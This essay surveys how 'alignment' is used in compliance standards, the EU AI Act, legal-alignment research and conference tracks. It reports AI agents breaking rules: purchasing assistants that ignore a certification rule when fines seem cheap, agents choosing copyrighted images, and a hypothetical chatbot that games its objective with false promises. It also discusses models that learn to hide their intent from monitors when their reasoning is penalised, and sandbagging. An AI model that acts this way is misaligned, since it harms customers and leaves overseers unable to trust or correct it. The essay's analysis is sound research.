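Compliance work means finding out which rules apply to an organisation and showing that it follows them. When compliance writers call something "aligned", as Akther and colleagues did, they may mean that a document matches a standard, that an organisation meets a regulation, or that an AI model has learned to follow legal rules. A company can achieve any one of these without the others. For example, it can copy a standard into its AI policy and then ignore the policy, or follow every rule that applies to it while using a model that would break the law if asked.

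### Aligned documents and aligned organisations

Managers used the word "alignment" long before AI researchers did. John Henderson and N. Venkatraman published their "strategic alignment model" in 1993, and information systems researchers have studied "business–IT alignment", the fit between a company's strategy and its computing, ever since. A bank that plans to grow through online lending but still approves loans on paper is badly aligned, even if its computers work perfectly. Auditors use the word similarly when they compare a company's procedures with the rules it has to follow.

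ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, belongs to this tradition. It sets requirements for an "AI management system", meaning an organisation's policies, responsibilities and procedures for AI. According to the scope statement in iTeh Standards' *Information technology*, it applies to any organisation that provides or uses products or services with AI in them. A certificate therefore describes the organisation, not a particular model. In the control titled "Alignment with other organizational policies", alignment means agreement between one set of documents and another. The organisation works out which of its other policies, such as those on privacy or security, are relevant to its aims for AI.

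The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a voluntary framework for managing AI risks. The framework lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI systems in NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), covering reliability, safety, security, accountability, explainability, privacy and fairness. Alignment is not on the list, though a model with the wrong goal might fail on reliability or safety. The framework's governance section does use the verb "align", but to describe fitting risk management to an organisation's principles and priorities. The wording may change, because NIST is revising the framework. One reason for the revision, according to NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2023), is a July 2025 plan in which the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change.

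Some of the spread of the word "alignment" comes from paraphrase. ISMS.online's *Understanding Leadership of ISO 42001 Requirement 5*, a guide from a company that sells compliance software, explains that top management must ensure that AI policy and objectives "align with the organisation's strategic direction". The standard's own wording is "compatible with". The first paragraph of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, refers to the use of AI "in accordance with Union values" (Council of the European Union, 2024). The catalogue entry in iTeh Standards' *2024/1689* changes this to "alignment with Union values". Nothing suggests that either writer had AI alignment research in mind, but a search for "AI" and "align\*" would find both paraphrases and miss the original sentences.

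Bibliometric studies of AI governance don't track the term "alignment". Keyword maps of research on the AI Act have education, ethics and ChatGPT near the centre. Azmi and colleagues didn't include "alignment" in their search, though their study covers governance as well as safety. A study that counted the term would have to separate papers about training a model from papers about matching a company's policy to the Act.

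### "Alignment with human intent"

The AI Act mentions alignment in a sense close to the original technical one. Recital 110, one of the Act's 180 introductory paragraphs, covers the "systemic risks" that could be posed by general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task and often form the basis of other products. The text in the European Commission's *Recital 110* includes among these risks "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". The same sentence separately lists weapons, hacking, models that copy themselves, harmful bias and disinformation.

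Legislators treated misalignment as one danger among several and linked it to losing control of a model. They did not specify whose intent counts, though the developer, the business that buys access to the model and the person using it may all want different things.

The phrase also has limited legal force. The online guide *Recitals* explains that recitals don't impose obligations, though courts and regulators use them to interpret the articles that do. The binding rules on general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union*. Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them and to assess and reduce that risk. These providers therefore have to consider alignment with human intent as an example of a systemic risk, but no article requires a model to be aligned.

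The Act also uses the word in a second sense. Annex XI, which lists the technical documentation that these providers have to keep, mentions alignment next to fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) as a way of adapting a model. This usage spread with RLHF. A provider could thoroughly document its alignment in this sense and still have the problem that recital 110 describes.

### What would an alignment audit check?

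An auditor has to know what to audit and which criterion to judge it by. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026) argue in *Position*, a paper for the machine learning conference ICML, that policymakers who mandate alignment audits have no clear basis for choosing between very different methods. Researchers use "AI alignment" for several ideals that can compete with each other, and the AI Act's discussion of auditing doesn't distinguish between them.

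An "alignment audit" could test a model for demographic bias or for the ability to self-replicate. To check for bias, an auditor might send a model the same loan application under different names and compare the decisions. To check for self-replication, an auditor might give the model access to a computer network and see whether it can install a working copy of itself elsewhere. A model could pass either test and fail the other. If a regulator asks only for an "alignment audit", the auditor can choose the easier test or the one they know how to run.

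Jha and colleagues accept that some projects, including evaluations by outside parties, serve several of the ideals. But they argue that an audit for one ideal cannot be relied on to help with the rest, because outside evaluations vary so widely in method and subject that an overseer could easily commission the wrong one. They want researchers to name both the thing being aligned and the target, and to explain the differences to policymakers.

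This is sound advice, but the AI Act is not the best example of the problem. Recital 110 lists bias and self-replication separately from alignment with human intent, so a regulator who read it would know these are different risks. The argument applies better to a contract or company policy that promises an "alignment audit" without further detail.

### A chatbot that passes its audit

Even a well-specified audit can miss that an AI system was trained on the wrong objective. Suppose a phone company wants its customer-service chatbot to get billing errors corrected. The compliance team turns rules into controls and collects evidence for an auditor, while the engineers choose an objective and train the chatbot to score well on it.

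| Step | Compliance process | Training process |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | **Requirement:** customers must know they are talking to a machine, and the company must protect their data | **Objective:** one point for each chat that the customer doesn't reopen within 48 hours |
| 2 | **Control:** the chatbot opens with a notice, hides card numbers and offers a link to a human | **Data:** records of past chats, with a note of which ones customers reopened |
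| 3 | **Evidence:** logs show the notice, the link and hidden card numbers in every chat | **Optimisation:** training makes high-scoring replies more likely |
| 4 | **Audit:** an auditor samples 50 chats and finds all three controls working | **Test:** engineers measure the score on 1,000 new chats |

At first the chatbot handles billing errors properly, opening a case and asking the customer for a copy of the bill. Of 1,000 customers, 150 come back within 48 hours to send theirs, so the chatbot earns 850 points, and the billing team corrects 900 bills. During training, the chatbot learns to reply that the company will correct the bill within five working days, without opening a case. Customers now have no reason to write again so soon. Only 20 do, so the chatbot earns 980 points, and nobody corrects any bills.

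The auditor finds nothing wrong because the chatbot still shows the notice, hides the card numbers and offers the link. The engineers see that the score has risen from 85% to 98%. As with the cleaning robot, the fault is in the objective, which none of the documented controls cover.

A good management system might catch this eventually. The summary of ISO/IEC 42001 in iTeh Standards' *prEN ISO/IEC 42001* includes monitoring, internal audits and corrective action, and someone who compared the chatbot's promises with the billing records would soon notice the missing cases. But managers need to know what to measure, because if they judge the chatbot by the 48-hour figure, their monitoring will show an improvement. Once they find the fault, engineers still have to change the objective and retrain the chatbot.

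A control can also be written down and still fail in practice. Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, had twelve language models act as a company's purchasing assistant. They instructed the models to keep costs down and included a note from the legal department requiring purchases over $1,000 to come from suppliers with an environmental certificate. An auditor who checked only these instructions would have found the rule in place. But the cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200 and the cheapest uncertified one $2,800, so the rule conflicted with keeping costs down.

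When the rule was firmly worded and no penalty was mentioned, ten of the twelve models complied every time. Okamoto and colleagues then added that an audit was unlikely and that the fine was $2,400. Breaking the rule also saves the company $2,400, so even a certain fine would only cancel the saving. If the chance of an audit is 10%, the expected fine is $240. Compliance fell from 100% to 34% for Gemini 3 Flash and to 48% for Gemma 4 31B, though five of the twelve models stayed at 100%. Economists have seen the same thing in people. When some daycare centres began fining parents for collecting their children late, more parents came late, apparently because they treated the fine as a price.

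In 96% of the more than 6,000 violations across all the experiments, the agent mentioned the rule in its stated reasoning before breaking it. An auditor who checked the logs of what the agents did, as well as their instructions, would have easily found most of the failures.

### Law as the alignment target

The phone company's chatbot probably broke the law too, since consumer protection law generally forbids misleading customers. If the engineers had managed to make it obey that law, it would not have made its false promise. Some legal scholars and computer scientists therefore propose aligning AI systems with the law. This proposal is the best argument for treating compliance as part of AI alignment, because it concerns how the AI system behaves, not only the organisation around it.

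*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) is about AI agents that can do computer-based tasks as well as human experts. It proposes designing these agents to refuse illegal actions even when those actions would serve the people they work for (summarised in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, 2025). The idea comes from the law of agency, which governs people who act on behalf of others. For example, an employee whose manager asks for a forged invoice still has a duty to obey the law. A law-following agent would also refuse to forge the invoice, although by Christiano's definition an agent that forged it as asked would be aligned with the manager.

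Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, survey a wider field that they call legal alignment. It includes using the content of law as a target for alignment, using methods of legal interpretation to guide an AI system's decisions, and borrowing legal structures such as a trustee's duty of loyalty. They distinguish legal alignment from regulating the companies that build and use AI, and write that it is no substitute for such regulation. In their account, a legally aligned agent would respect copyright when building a website whether or not copyright law applies to AI systems themselves.

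They argue for law mainly because it is legitimate. Companies currently write most of the rules that language models learn to follow, with little public input. In a democracy, people can take part in and challenge the process that makes laws, and courts have long experience of applying those laws to unexpected cases. Law is also an existing, if imperfect, attempt at the fair principles that Gabriel, a co-author of the survey, had earlier called for. Legislators keep updating it, although developers would still have to update their models to match.

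The approach shares some of law's difficulties. An agent in one country may serve a user in another through a company in a third, so somebody has to decide whose law it follows. Many offences depend on intent, which is hard to establish for a machine. The argument from legitimacy is much weaker where the government is not democratic.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) draws a still closer connection, arguing that law and alignment "have the same shape" because both have to guide future decisions with language written in advance. The paper recommends combining general principles with examples of how to apply them, much as judges use principles and past cases. The field's vocabulary has also begun to widen. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, give "law-following AI" three related meanings, the first of which is a type of AI technology.

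#### Do agents obey the law?

Several groups have tested how often agents break the law when nobody asks them to. In *EU-Agent-Bench*, Lichkovski, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) gave seven models innocent-looking requests in six areas of EU law, including data protection, copyright and consumer protection. An agent could carry out each request legally or illegally. The team wrote 60 requests, expanded them to 600 variants and ran each variant ten times. They counted a run as lawful if none of the values the agent entered into its tools broke the law.

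The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, acted lawfully in 55.3% of runs and the worst, Qwen3 14B, in 38.1%. The margin of error was about nine points either way, so most of the ranking is uncertain. Gemini's results barely changed when its instructions included the text of the relevant laws and an explicit order to comply. The team dropped any run in which the agent didn't use the tool in question. That left only about 30% of runs in the worst-affected category, so its figures may not be typical. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

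*Copyright-Bench* (Hui, Bloomfield and Kolt, 2026) covers only copyright law. Eleven models, acting as agents, had to choose images for websites, merchandise and investor presentations from a pool of 100 public-domain photographs and 100 copyrighted ones. The two kinds looked alike, but the agents could use a tool to read each file's copyright notice. The table shows how often they chose a copyrighted image, with the range across models and tasks.

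| Request | Proprietary models | Open-weights models | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mention of copyright | 38–44% | 45–50% | 33–40% |
| Reminder to respect copyright | 10–18% | 18–25% | 0–7% |
| User in a hurry and not worried about licences | 20–38% | 52–67% | 46–50% |

Half the images in the pool are copyrighted, so an agent that never looked at the notices would choose a copyrighted one about half the time. The results in the first row are not far from that. Hui and colleagues examined 100 violations and found that in about 45 the agent had never opened the copyright information. That looks more like carelessness than a willingness to break the law, and a reminder corrected much of it. People responded even better to the reminder, although the study had only about 15 people for each combination of task and request.

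The last row is harder to explain, because proprietary models chose fewer copyrighted images when the user dismissed licences than when the user didn't mention them. Hui and colleagues suggest that any mention of licences, even an instruction to ignore them, may make these models more careful. If so, their good behaviour depends partly on someone mentioning licences, which often won't happen in ordinary work.

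#### Training a model on legal rules

Hu, Jing and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Compliance*, went beyond testing and trained a model to apply the AI Act and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. They split each law into chains of clauses. For each chain, a large language model, DeepSeek-V3.1, wrote one story in which an AI system did something prohibited and one in which its conduct was permitted. This produced 1,684 cases for the AI Act and 1,012 for the GDPR, half of which the team kept for testing.

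They started from Qwen3-8B, a fairly small model. It first learned to imitate DeepSeek's legal reasoning and then improved by reinforcement learning. For each case, it wrote five answers, each with a line of reasoning and a verdict of "prohibited" or "permitted". The reward was:

reward = F × (C + 1/9)

F is 1 if the answer has the required format, and C is 1 if the verdict matches the case's label. Otherwise, each is 0. A correct verdict in the right format scores about 1.11, a wrong verdict in the right format scores 0.11, and an answer in the wrong format scores 0. Training then raised the probability of answers that scored above the average of the five. Unlike in RLHF, the label takes the place of human preference, so no person compares the answers.

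| Model | AI Act cases judged correctly | GDPR cases judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 50% | 50% |
| Qwen3-8B before training | 56.4% | 65.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 59.0% | 64.0% |
| Model from *Context Reasoner* | 57.2% | 62.9% |
| Qwen3-8B after training | 66.9% | 77.3% |

The trained model did better than every other model in the comparison, including one from *Context Reasoner* (2025), an earlier project that also rewarded a model for reaching the right legal verdict. The earlier model's weak results on the new cases suggest that such training may not carry over well from one set of cases to another.

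DeepSeek wrote the stories, but when it judged them, its verdicts matched the labels only 59% and 64% of the time, which casts doubt on the labels. Many of the stories may be too ambiguous to have a clear answer, and the trained model may partly have learned how DeepSeek writes a "prohibited" story. Three doctoral students gave a sample of the cases an average rating above 95% for how well they matched the legal provisions, but this doesn't show that a reader who hadn't seen the labels would reach the same verdicts.

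The training also teaches the model to judge stories about other AI systems, but law-following AI requires a model to obey the law itself. A model that recognises an illegal act may still commit one, just as the purchasing assistants mentioned the rule and then broke it. Developers could usefully have a model like this check an agent's actions and block the illegal ones, but that would be a form of control, like a cap on an agent's payments.

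Obeying the law would not be enough either. Kolt and colleagues call legal alignment a "lower bound", since plenty of harmful or unhelpful conduct is legal. For example, the phone company's chatbot could stop making false promises and instead send every customer an accurate twelve-page guide to disputing a bill. Most customers would not write again within 48 hours, so the chatbot would still score well, even though many of them would have given up and paid.

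## Why researchers adopt a popular label

A researcher who trains a chatbot to follow a shop's returns policy could title the paper "Teaching a chatbot a returns policy" or "Aligning a language model with company policy". The experiment is the same, but with the second title, people who search for work on alignment will find the paper. The researcher can also submit the paper to a conference track on alignment or cite it in an application for alignment funding, such as the fund of more than £15 million that Britain's AI Security Institute launched in July 2025. The second title also connects a modest result to the problem of controlling very capable AI, which many people consider urgent.

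Company policies may add to this pressure. Silva and Oduro argue that AI companies' safety frameworks determine which evaluations people build, and that these evaluations shape which research can get funded and published. They counted papers, not grants, so their study doesn't test the claim about funding.

### A conference track on alignment

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) runs one of the largest AI conferences. Its *Call for Papers for the Special Track on Safe and Robust AI* announced a new track for 2023, with topics such as safe control and formal methods, which use mathematical proof to check a system. For 2024, AAAI added "responsible" to the track's name and added fairness, explainability and generative AI to its topics, but neither year's call mentions alignment.

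For 2025, AAAI announced a special track on AI alignment, with new chairs and a new list of topics. One paragraph of the call still used "SRRAI", the old track's abbreviation, which suggests that AAAI had renamed an existing track. Three of the 66 papers in the track's AAAI (2025) proceedings are about verifying neural networks, which fits the older calls better than the new one. But another paper is about whether an AI system will let a person switch it off when the two have different information. This is part of the original technical problem of alignment, so AAAI had changed the track's subject matter as well as its name.

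The AAAI (2025) call for the 2026 track, which prompted Liberman's word counts on Language Log, lists eight topics. The table pairs each topic with a paper from the AAAI (2026) proceedings. The proceedings don't show which topic the authors chose, so the pairings are based on the papers' titles.

| Topic in the call | An accepted paper that would fit |
|---|---|
| Value alignment and reward modelling | A proof about how fast RLHF converges when people compare pairs of answers |
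| Scalable oversight and control | Confirmation bias as an obstacle to supervising AI |
| Robustness and security | Attacks on models that predict share prices |
| Interpretability | An explainable system for diagnosing melanoma |
| Governance | Detecting companies that split up computing work to avoid rules |
| Superintelligence | Training a stronger model under a weaker one's supervision |
| Evaluation | A test of how well language models write Chinese essays |
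| Participation | Trade-offs in aligning a model with plural values |

Reward modelling, oversight and superintelligence relate fairly directly to the original technical problem. Robustness covers systems that "work well in new or adversarial environments", which nearly every engineer wants. Interpretability includes explaining models to "a diverse set of stakeholders", a group that includes dermatologists. Governance concerns the people who build AI, and participation belongs to what Gabriel called the normative part of alignment. The essay test is harder to place because the call covers evaluating safety and alignment techniques, not evaluating writing.

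The proceedings still include papers on the original problem. One from 2026 is about reward functions that treat a means to a goal as the goal itself. But no title in either year's proceedings contains the word "superintelligence".

Most authors didn't put the track's name in their titles. Some form of "align" appears in 19 of the 66 titles from 2025 (29%) and 40 of the 106 from 2026 (38%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. Only two of the 172 titles contain the phrase "AI alignment", one of them as part of "human–AI alignment". One of the 40 titles from 2026 contains "shape-realism alignment metric", which refers to a metric for judging 3D shapes.

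The alignment track is small. Silva and Oduro's collection has 3,182 papers from AAAI's main track in 2025, about 48 times as many as the alignment track had. From 2025 to 2026, the number of accepted alignment papers rose by 61%, while the number of main-track papers under review nearly doubled to roughly 23,000, according to the AAAI (2026) summary. Accepted papers and papers under review aren't directly comparable, but these figures don't suggest a rush into alignment. The summary doesn't report how many people submitted to the alignment track, so we can't tell from it whether it was easier to get a paper accepted there.

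The rules give authors some reasons to use the label that have little to do with their subject. Reviewers judge whether a paper situates itself "within the field of AI Alignment", so authors have to cite alignment research to do well. This weakens the test of shared citations. A paper on melanoma that cites Christiano may draw on his ideas, or its authors may have added the citation to satisfy a reviewer.

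A later deadline can also give researchers a reason to adopt the label. For its 2027 conference, AAAI set a main-track deadline of 28 July 2026, but the AAAI (2026) call for the alignment track gave authors until 21 August. To move a paper from the main track, authors had to withdraw it and submit it again. Calling a paper alignment research could therefore give an author 24 more days to work on it.

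The 2027 alignment call is broader than earlier calls in some ways and narrower in others. It has ten topics instead of eight and 22 keywords instead of 12, including new topics on human–AI interaction and the effects of many AI systems on institutions and labour. AAAI's main call also invites work on "economic incentives, institutional accountability". But the alignment call now specifies robustness of "alignment and/or safety properties", which would make an attack on share-price models harder to justify. It also replaces "superintelligence" with recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do AI research. A count based on track membership would therefore measure something slightly different each year.

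### How other conferences name the same work

The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) asks authors to choose a primary area for each paper. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) counts 535 papers from 2024 under "Societal Considerations including Fairness, Safety, Privacy". By 2026, the area's name on the submission form was "alignment, fairness, safety, privacy, and societal considerations". One paper in that area describes an attack on image compression software, and its keywords don't include alignment.

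Anyone who counted alignment papers by ICLR's categories would therefore find none in 2024 and probably hundreds in 2026, even if no researcher had changed subject or vocabulary. However, the topic lists in ICLR's public calls for 2026 and 2027 still use the wording without "alignment". The *Call For Papers 2026* from NeurIPS, another leading machine learning conference, has no heading for alignment or safety; the nearest is "Socio-technical aspects of AI".

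*Reviewer Scores Are Not Comparable Across Research Areas in ML Peer Review* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on whether a fashionable topic helps a paper get accepted. The study covers 50,289 papers submitted to ICLR between 2021 and 2026. It compares ten fast-growing topics, such as mathematical reasoning, with ten that were shrinking or growing slowly, such as image segmentation.

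| | Accepted in 2025 | Accepted in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ten fast-growing topics | 40.5% | 32.5% |
| Ten shrinking or slow-growing topics | 27.5% | 24.6% |

Papers on the growing topics also tended to get higher scores from reviewers, so they may have been better. Even among papers with the same score, acceptance rates varied by topic, and topics have partly separate pools of reviewers. Topics whose paper titles used more promotional language did not have higher acceptance rates (the correlation was about 0.01).

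Alignment isn't one of the ten fast-growing topics. The area that ICLR later renamed was among those with the largest disadvantage in 2024, though Xu and colleagues warn that its vague definition may partly explain this. The advantage of a popular topic therefore seems real but modest, and nobody has shown that using the word "alignment" gives a paper that advantage.

A new peer-reviewed journal, the Alignment Journal, describes its scope as the scientific foundations of "understanding, predicting and steering AI systems". Papers on melanoma or essay writing fit that scope less obviously. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who developed the cooperative game with Russell, has co-chaired the AAAI track since 2025 and is on the journal's senior editorial board. Evidently, one person can support both the track's broad use of the term and the journal's more technical one.

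### Boundary objects and umbrella terms

Sociologists of science have studied how groups work together when they mean different things by the same word. In a 1989 study of a zoology museum in Berkeley, Susan Leigh Star and James Griesemer introduced the term "boundary object" for something flexible enough for each group to use for its own purposes, but stable enough for all of them to recognise as the same thing. The museum's director wanted evidence about how animals adapt to their environment, amateur collectors wanted to preserve California's nature, and trappers wanted to be paid. They didn't need to agree on what a specimen meant, as long as everyone recorded the time and place of capture in the same way.

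If alignment works as a boundary object, engineers, ethicists and lawyers should keep their separate meanings of the term and still cooperate. They do keep separate meanings, but it is doubtful that they cooperate, because they can share a conference track without using one another's work. Star complained in 2010 that later writers had kept the idea of flexible meaning but neglected the working arrangements that made cooperation possible.

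A dataset of human preferences is a better candidate than the word "alignment" for something different fields can share. An engineer can use it to train a reward model, and an ethicist can use it to ask whose preferences it records. Both need to know who the raters were and what instructions they received. Kirk and colleagues want researchers to report this information.

Arie Rip and Jan-Peter Voß (2013) studied umbrella terms, which group many lines of research and link them to a promise that policymakers care about, such as sustainability. The promise helps researchers get funding, but they then have to show that their work is relevant to that promise. If "alignment" is an umbrella term, its use would follow funding and official categories more closely than technical discoveries. Researchers would stretch the term to cover work they already do, and some would drop it if the promise lost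 its appeal.

The renamed categories at AAAI and ICLR fit this account. The timing is less clear, because RLHF, a technical advance, gave researchers a reason to talk about aligning language models before either conference changed its categories.

### The nanotechnology precedent

The engineer Eric Drexler popularised the word "nanotechnology" in 1986 with *Engines of Creation*, a book about machines that would build things molecule by molecule. In January 2000, President Clinton announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative, which defined the field mainly by size, as the control of matter at roughly 1 to 100 nanometres. The initiative's budget grew from $464 million in 2001 to about $1.9 billion in 2010.

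Many chemists and materials scientists had worked at the nanoscale for decades, so they could adopt the term "nanotechnology" without changing their experiments. Eric Drexler began calling his own proposal "molecular manufacturing". In 2003 Richard Smalley, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist and prominent supporter of the National Nanotechnology Initiative, argued in print that Drexler's machines could not work.

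Rip and Voß used nanotechnology as one of their cases, so it isn't an independent test of their idea, but the history fits it well. A promise attracted public money, and many kinds of existing research then came under the term. The idea of a boundary object explains how officials, chemists and investors could all use the word with different meanings. It explains less well why they fought over it, or why the person who had popularized it needed another name for his own work.

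Companies also had to decide whether to use the nanotechnology label. For *Hedging Your Bets* (2013), Nina Granqvist, Stine Grodal and Jennifer Woolley interviewed executives about how they presented their companies. Some claimed the label, some avoided it, and others hedged by associating their companies with it only loosely. The choice depended on a company's technical capability, but also on how executives expected investors and other audiences to react. The label was therefore a poor guide to what a company could do, since a capable company might avoid it and a less capable one might claim it.

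The dotcom boom provides a cleaner measure of a label's value. In *A Rose.com by Any Other Name*, Michael Cooper, Orlin Dimitrov and Raghavendra Rau (2001) studied 95 companies that changed to internet-related names in 1998 and 1999. Over the ten days around the announcement, their shares gained about 74% more than would otherwise have been expected. The gain was similar whether or not a company did much business online, so investors were apparently paying for the name.

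The comparison with these cases is limited. Researchers can use a microscope to check whether a particle is 50 nanometres wide, but they have no such test for whether a paper is about alignment. Nanotechnology also had a single large government programme with an official definition, while alignment's many funders, companies and conferences each choose their own. Reviewers have to read at least some of a paper, whereas investors in 1999 could buy shares because of a company's name alone. Early alignment researchers also still influence where people publish, although the nanotechnology initiative left out Drexler. Hadfield-Menell helps to run the AAAI track, and Christiano is on the Alignment Journal's advisory board.

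### Relabelling, convergence and inherited usage

A paper can get the label "alignment" in at least three ways. In deliberate relabelling, researchers present unchanged work under the new term because they expect to gain from it. In honest convergence, they arrive at the same problem from their own field and find that the term fits. Economists who have long studied the principal-agent problem, for example, now hold workshops on incentives and AI alignment. In inherited usage, the term comes with a method, a textbook or a form, and researchers use it because everyone around them does. A student who learned from Xiao and Zhu's textbook that language models have an "alignment stage" can write about one without any strategic motive.

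Researchers may adopt a popular label because it describes their work or because it is fashionable, and publication data may not distinguish the two. Dieng (2026) announced the sixth edition of a series on algorithmic fairness, the *ICLR 2026 AFAA Workshop*, under the title "Algorithmic Fairness Across Alignment Procedures and Agentic Systems". Fairness researchers have good reason to study RLHF, since it can change how a model treats different groups, and "alignment" is now an ordinary name for such training. But the title alone doesn't show whether the organisers chose the word for that reason or only because it was fashionable.

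A series of papers by the same researchers is better evidence of why they adopted a label than a single title, but it is still weak evidence. Matteo Francobaldi and Michele Lombardi had a paper on building safety guarantees into machine learning in AAAI's 2025 alignment track. In the 2026 track, they and a third co-author had a paper on provably enforcing properties of neural networks. Neither title mentions alignment. A database that records the track would count both papers as alignment research, although the researchers may only have submitted them to the track that AAAI offered for such work.

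Records that show a change of label as it happens would be better evidence. If an author withdrew a paper from AAAI's main track in August 2026 and resubmitted it to the alignment track, comparing the two versions would show whether anything besides the framing had changed. Even identical text wouldn't prove opportunism, since the author might have noticed the alignment track late and thought it a better fit. Finding out why researchers chose the label would require asking them, as Granqvist and her colleagues asked executives, and nobody appears to have done this for alignment.

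## Whether the wider meaning hides the problem of instilling goals

A melanoma paper in a conference track on alignment does little harm. It would be more serious if people heard about progress on "alignment" and assumed it included progress on the original technical problem of making an AI system pursue the goals it is meant to pursue. In the same ICML paper that questions alignment audits, Jha and colleagues also argue that the term covers competing ideals, so work towards one can set back another.

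### Three ideals

Jha and colleagues define each ideal by what researchers want to align and what they want to align it with.

| Ideal | What researchers want to align | With what | A system is misaligned if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task Reliability | AI behaviour they can measure on particular tasks | The developers' intentions | its outputs fall short of the most competent ones possible |
| Social Judiciousness | AI systems in realistic use | Some outside moral or social standard | its outputs create, perpetuate or worsen undesirable trends in society |
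| Takeover Avoidance | Whatever a future system with general or superhuman intelligence optimises for | Targets that don't involve a takeover | it optimises for undesirable effects in the real world |

InstructGPT is their main example of Task Reliability. Social Judiciousness concerns an AI system together with the people and institutions around it. A video site's recommender may maximise clicks as its designers intended and still be misaligned in this sense, because it leaves viewers addicted or politically polarised. Thick, socioaffective and decolonial alignment all fall under Social Judiciousness. Takeover Avoidance comes from the fear that a system smarter than people would hide its real objective until nobody could interfere.

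None of these is quite the original technical problem. The cleaning robot that empties its bag to collect the same dust again fails at Task Reliability. A robot with a weak motor fails there too, although only the first robot pursues the wrong goal. A superintelligent system with the wrong goal fails at Takeover Avoidance. The classification therefore puts wrong goals under different headings, depending on how capable the system is.

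Jha and colleagues come closer to the original problem with "preference alignment", a term they suggest for experiments on current systems. A system is preference-aligned if it has something like preferences and they are desirable by some standard. The robot with the weak motor could meet this definition, but the one that empties its bag probably would not.

### Why the ideals might compete

People who fear an AI takeover worry about a system that is very good at pursuing the wrong goal, while many people who study social harms worry about systems that work badly. For example, face recognition software may make more mistakes with darker-skinned people if its training data includes too few of them, and police who rely on it may then arrest the wrong person. A more capable system would cause fewer harms of this kind, but it could do more damage if it had the wrong goal. Jha and colleagues add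 that competent systems can cause social harms too, as when somebody uses a persuasive chatbot to manipulate people. In such cases, the two groups may want the same thing.

Their other argument concerns the difference between securing behaviour that developers want and excluding behaviour they don't want. In logic there is no difference:

For every action: if the system does it, the developers want it.

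For every action: if the developers don't want it, the system doesn't do it.

These statements are equivalent in principle, but they differ in practice because nobody can check every action. Suppose a company tests an AI travel agent by checking the flight tickets from 500 trial bookings, and all 500 are correct. If the agent also sent the traveller's passport number to an outside website in 20 of those trials, it would still score 100%, because nobody thought to look for that.

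Training for a good score can even make the unwanted behaviour worse. Jha and colleagues cite OpenAI's models o3 and o4-mini as an example of mathematical progress accompanied by more errors elsewhere, since both made things up more often than the earlier GPT-4.5 on a test of factual questions. But the three models were trained separately and differed in many ways, so the comparison can't show that better mathematics caused the errors.

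OpenAI's research on models that write out their reasoning before they answer provides a better example. If developers penalise reasoning that looks bad, the model may learn to hide its intent while behaving the same way. Its visible output then looks more acceptable, which counts as progress in Task Reliability, but anyone who wants to know what the model is pursuing loses a warning sign. This conflict bears directly on the original technical problem of instilling goals.

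### The hallucination example

Jha and colleagues give more weight to hallucinations, the false statements that language models present as fact. Researchers who care about social harm want fewer of them so that fewer users are misinformed. Researchers who fear a takeover may object that a model that hallucinates less is more competent, and therefore more dangerous unless its developers also add specific safeguards.

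Whether this is right depends on how developers reduce the hallucinations. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that models keep guessing because most tests reward it. Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 10% chance of guessing correctly gains 0.1 points on average by guessing and nothing by answering "I don't know". If the test instead deducts a point for a wrong answer, a guess scores 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8 points on average, so "I don't know" scores higher.

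A model might have learned the answers to 60 out of 100 questions and guess the other 40, getting four of them right. Its developers could train it to answer "I don't know" instead of guessing, or teach it more facts so that it has learned 90 answers and guesses ten.

| Version of the model | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 64 | 36 | 0 |
| Trained to admit ignorance | 60 | 0 | 40 |
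| Taught more facts | 91 | 9 | 0 |

Both changes reduce misinformation. The model that answers "I don't know" to some questions has gained no facts, so it is hard to see how the change would help it take over anything. But it gives four fewer right answers, and a test that counts only right answers would record this as a loss of Task Reliability. The conflict Jha and colleagues describe arises only for the model that learned more facts.

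Experiments show that developers can reduce hallucinations without adding knowledge. In *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026), a written instruction to decline when evidence was missing reduced hallucinations to zero for two OpenAI models on a 50-question test, but both models also declined 10% of the questions they could have answered. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026), reinforcement learning with a moderate reward for saying "I don't know" significantly reduced wrong answers without severely harming performance, particularly in larger models.

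Someone worried about takeover could reply that knowing the limits of your knowledge is a skill, and that it would help a scheming system make fewer mistakes. That is possible, but it is a much weaker reason for concern than a general increase in competence.

RLHF can also create a conflict within Task Reliability. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), human raters often prefer confident answers to hedged ones, so a reward model trained on their choices may score a plausible made-up answer above an admission of ignorance. OpenAI told InstructGPT's contractors to reward humility, and the resulting model hedged too much. In both cases, the model may satisfy its raters without giving the user a better answer.

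### Do the ideals compete in practice?

Jha and colleagues offer no measurements of how often the ideals conflict. They defend this choice by saying that researchers have to understand the different concepts before they can design a study to compare them. This is a good defence of their definitions, but whether the priorities compete often enough to matter is a question of fact. They propose two questions for future research:

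- How much do changes that reduce hallucinations increase the abilities a model would need for scheming?
- Does improving a model's situational awareness, its knowledge of what it is and what circumstances it is in, increase its capacity for "sandbagging", or deliberately doing badly on a safety test?

Nobody appears to have answered either question directly. The closest evidence on hallucinations is about deception, and the evidence on what models can do differs from the evidence on what they tend to do.

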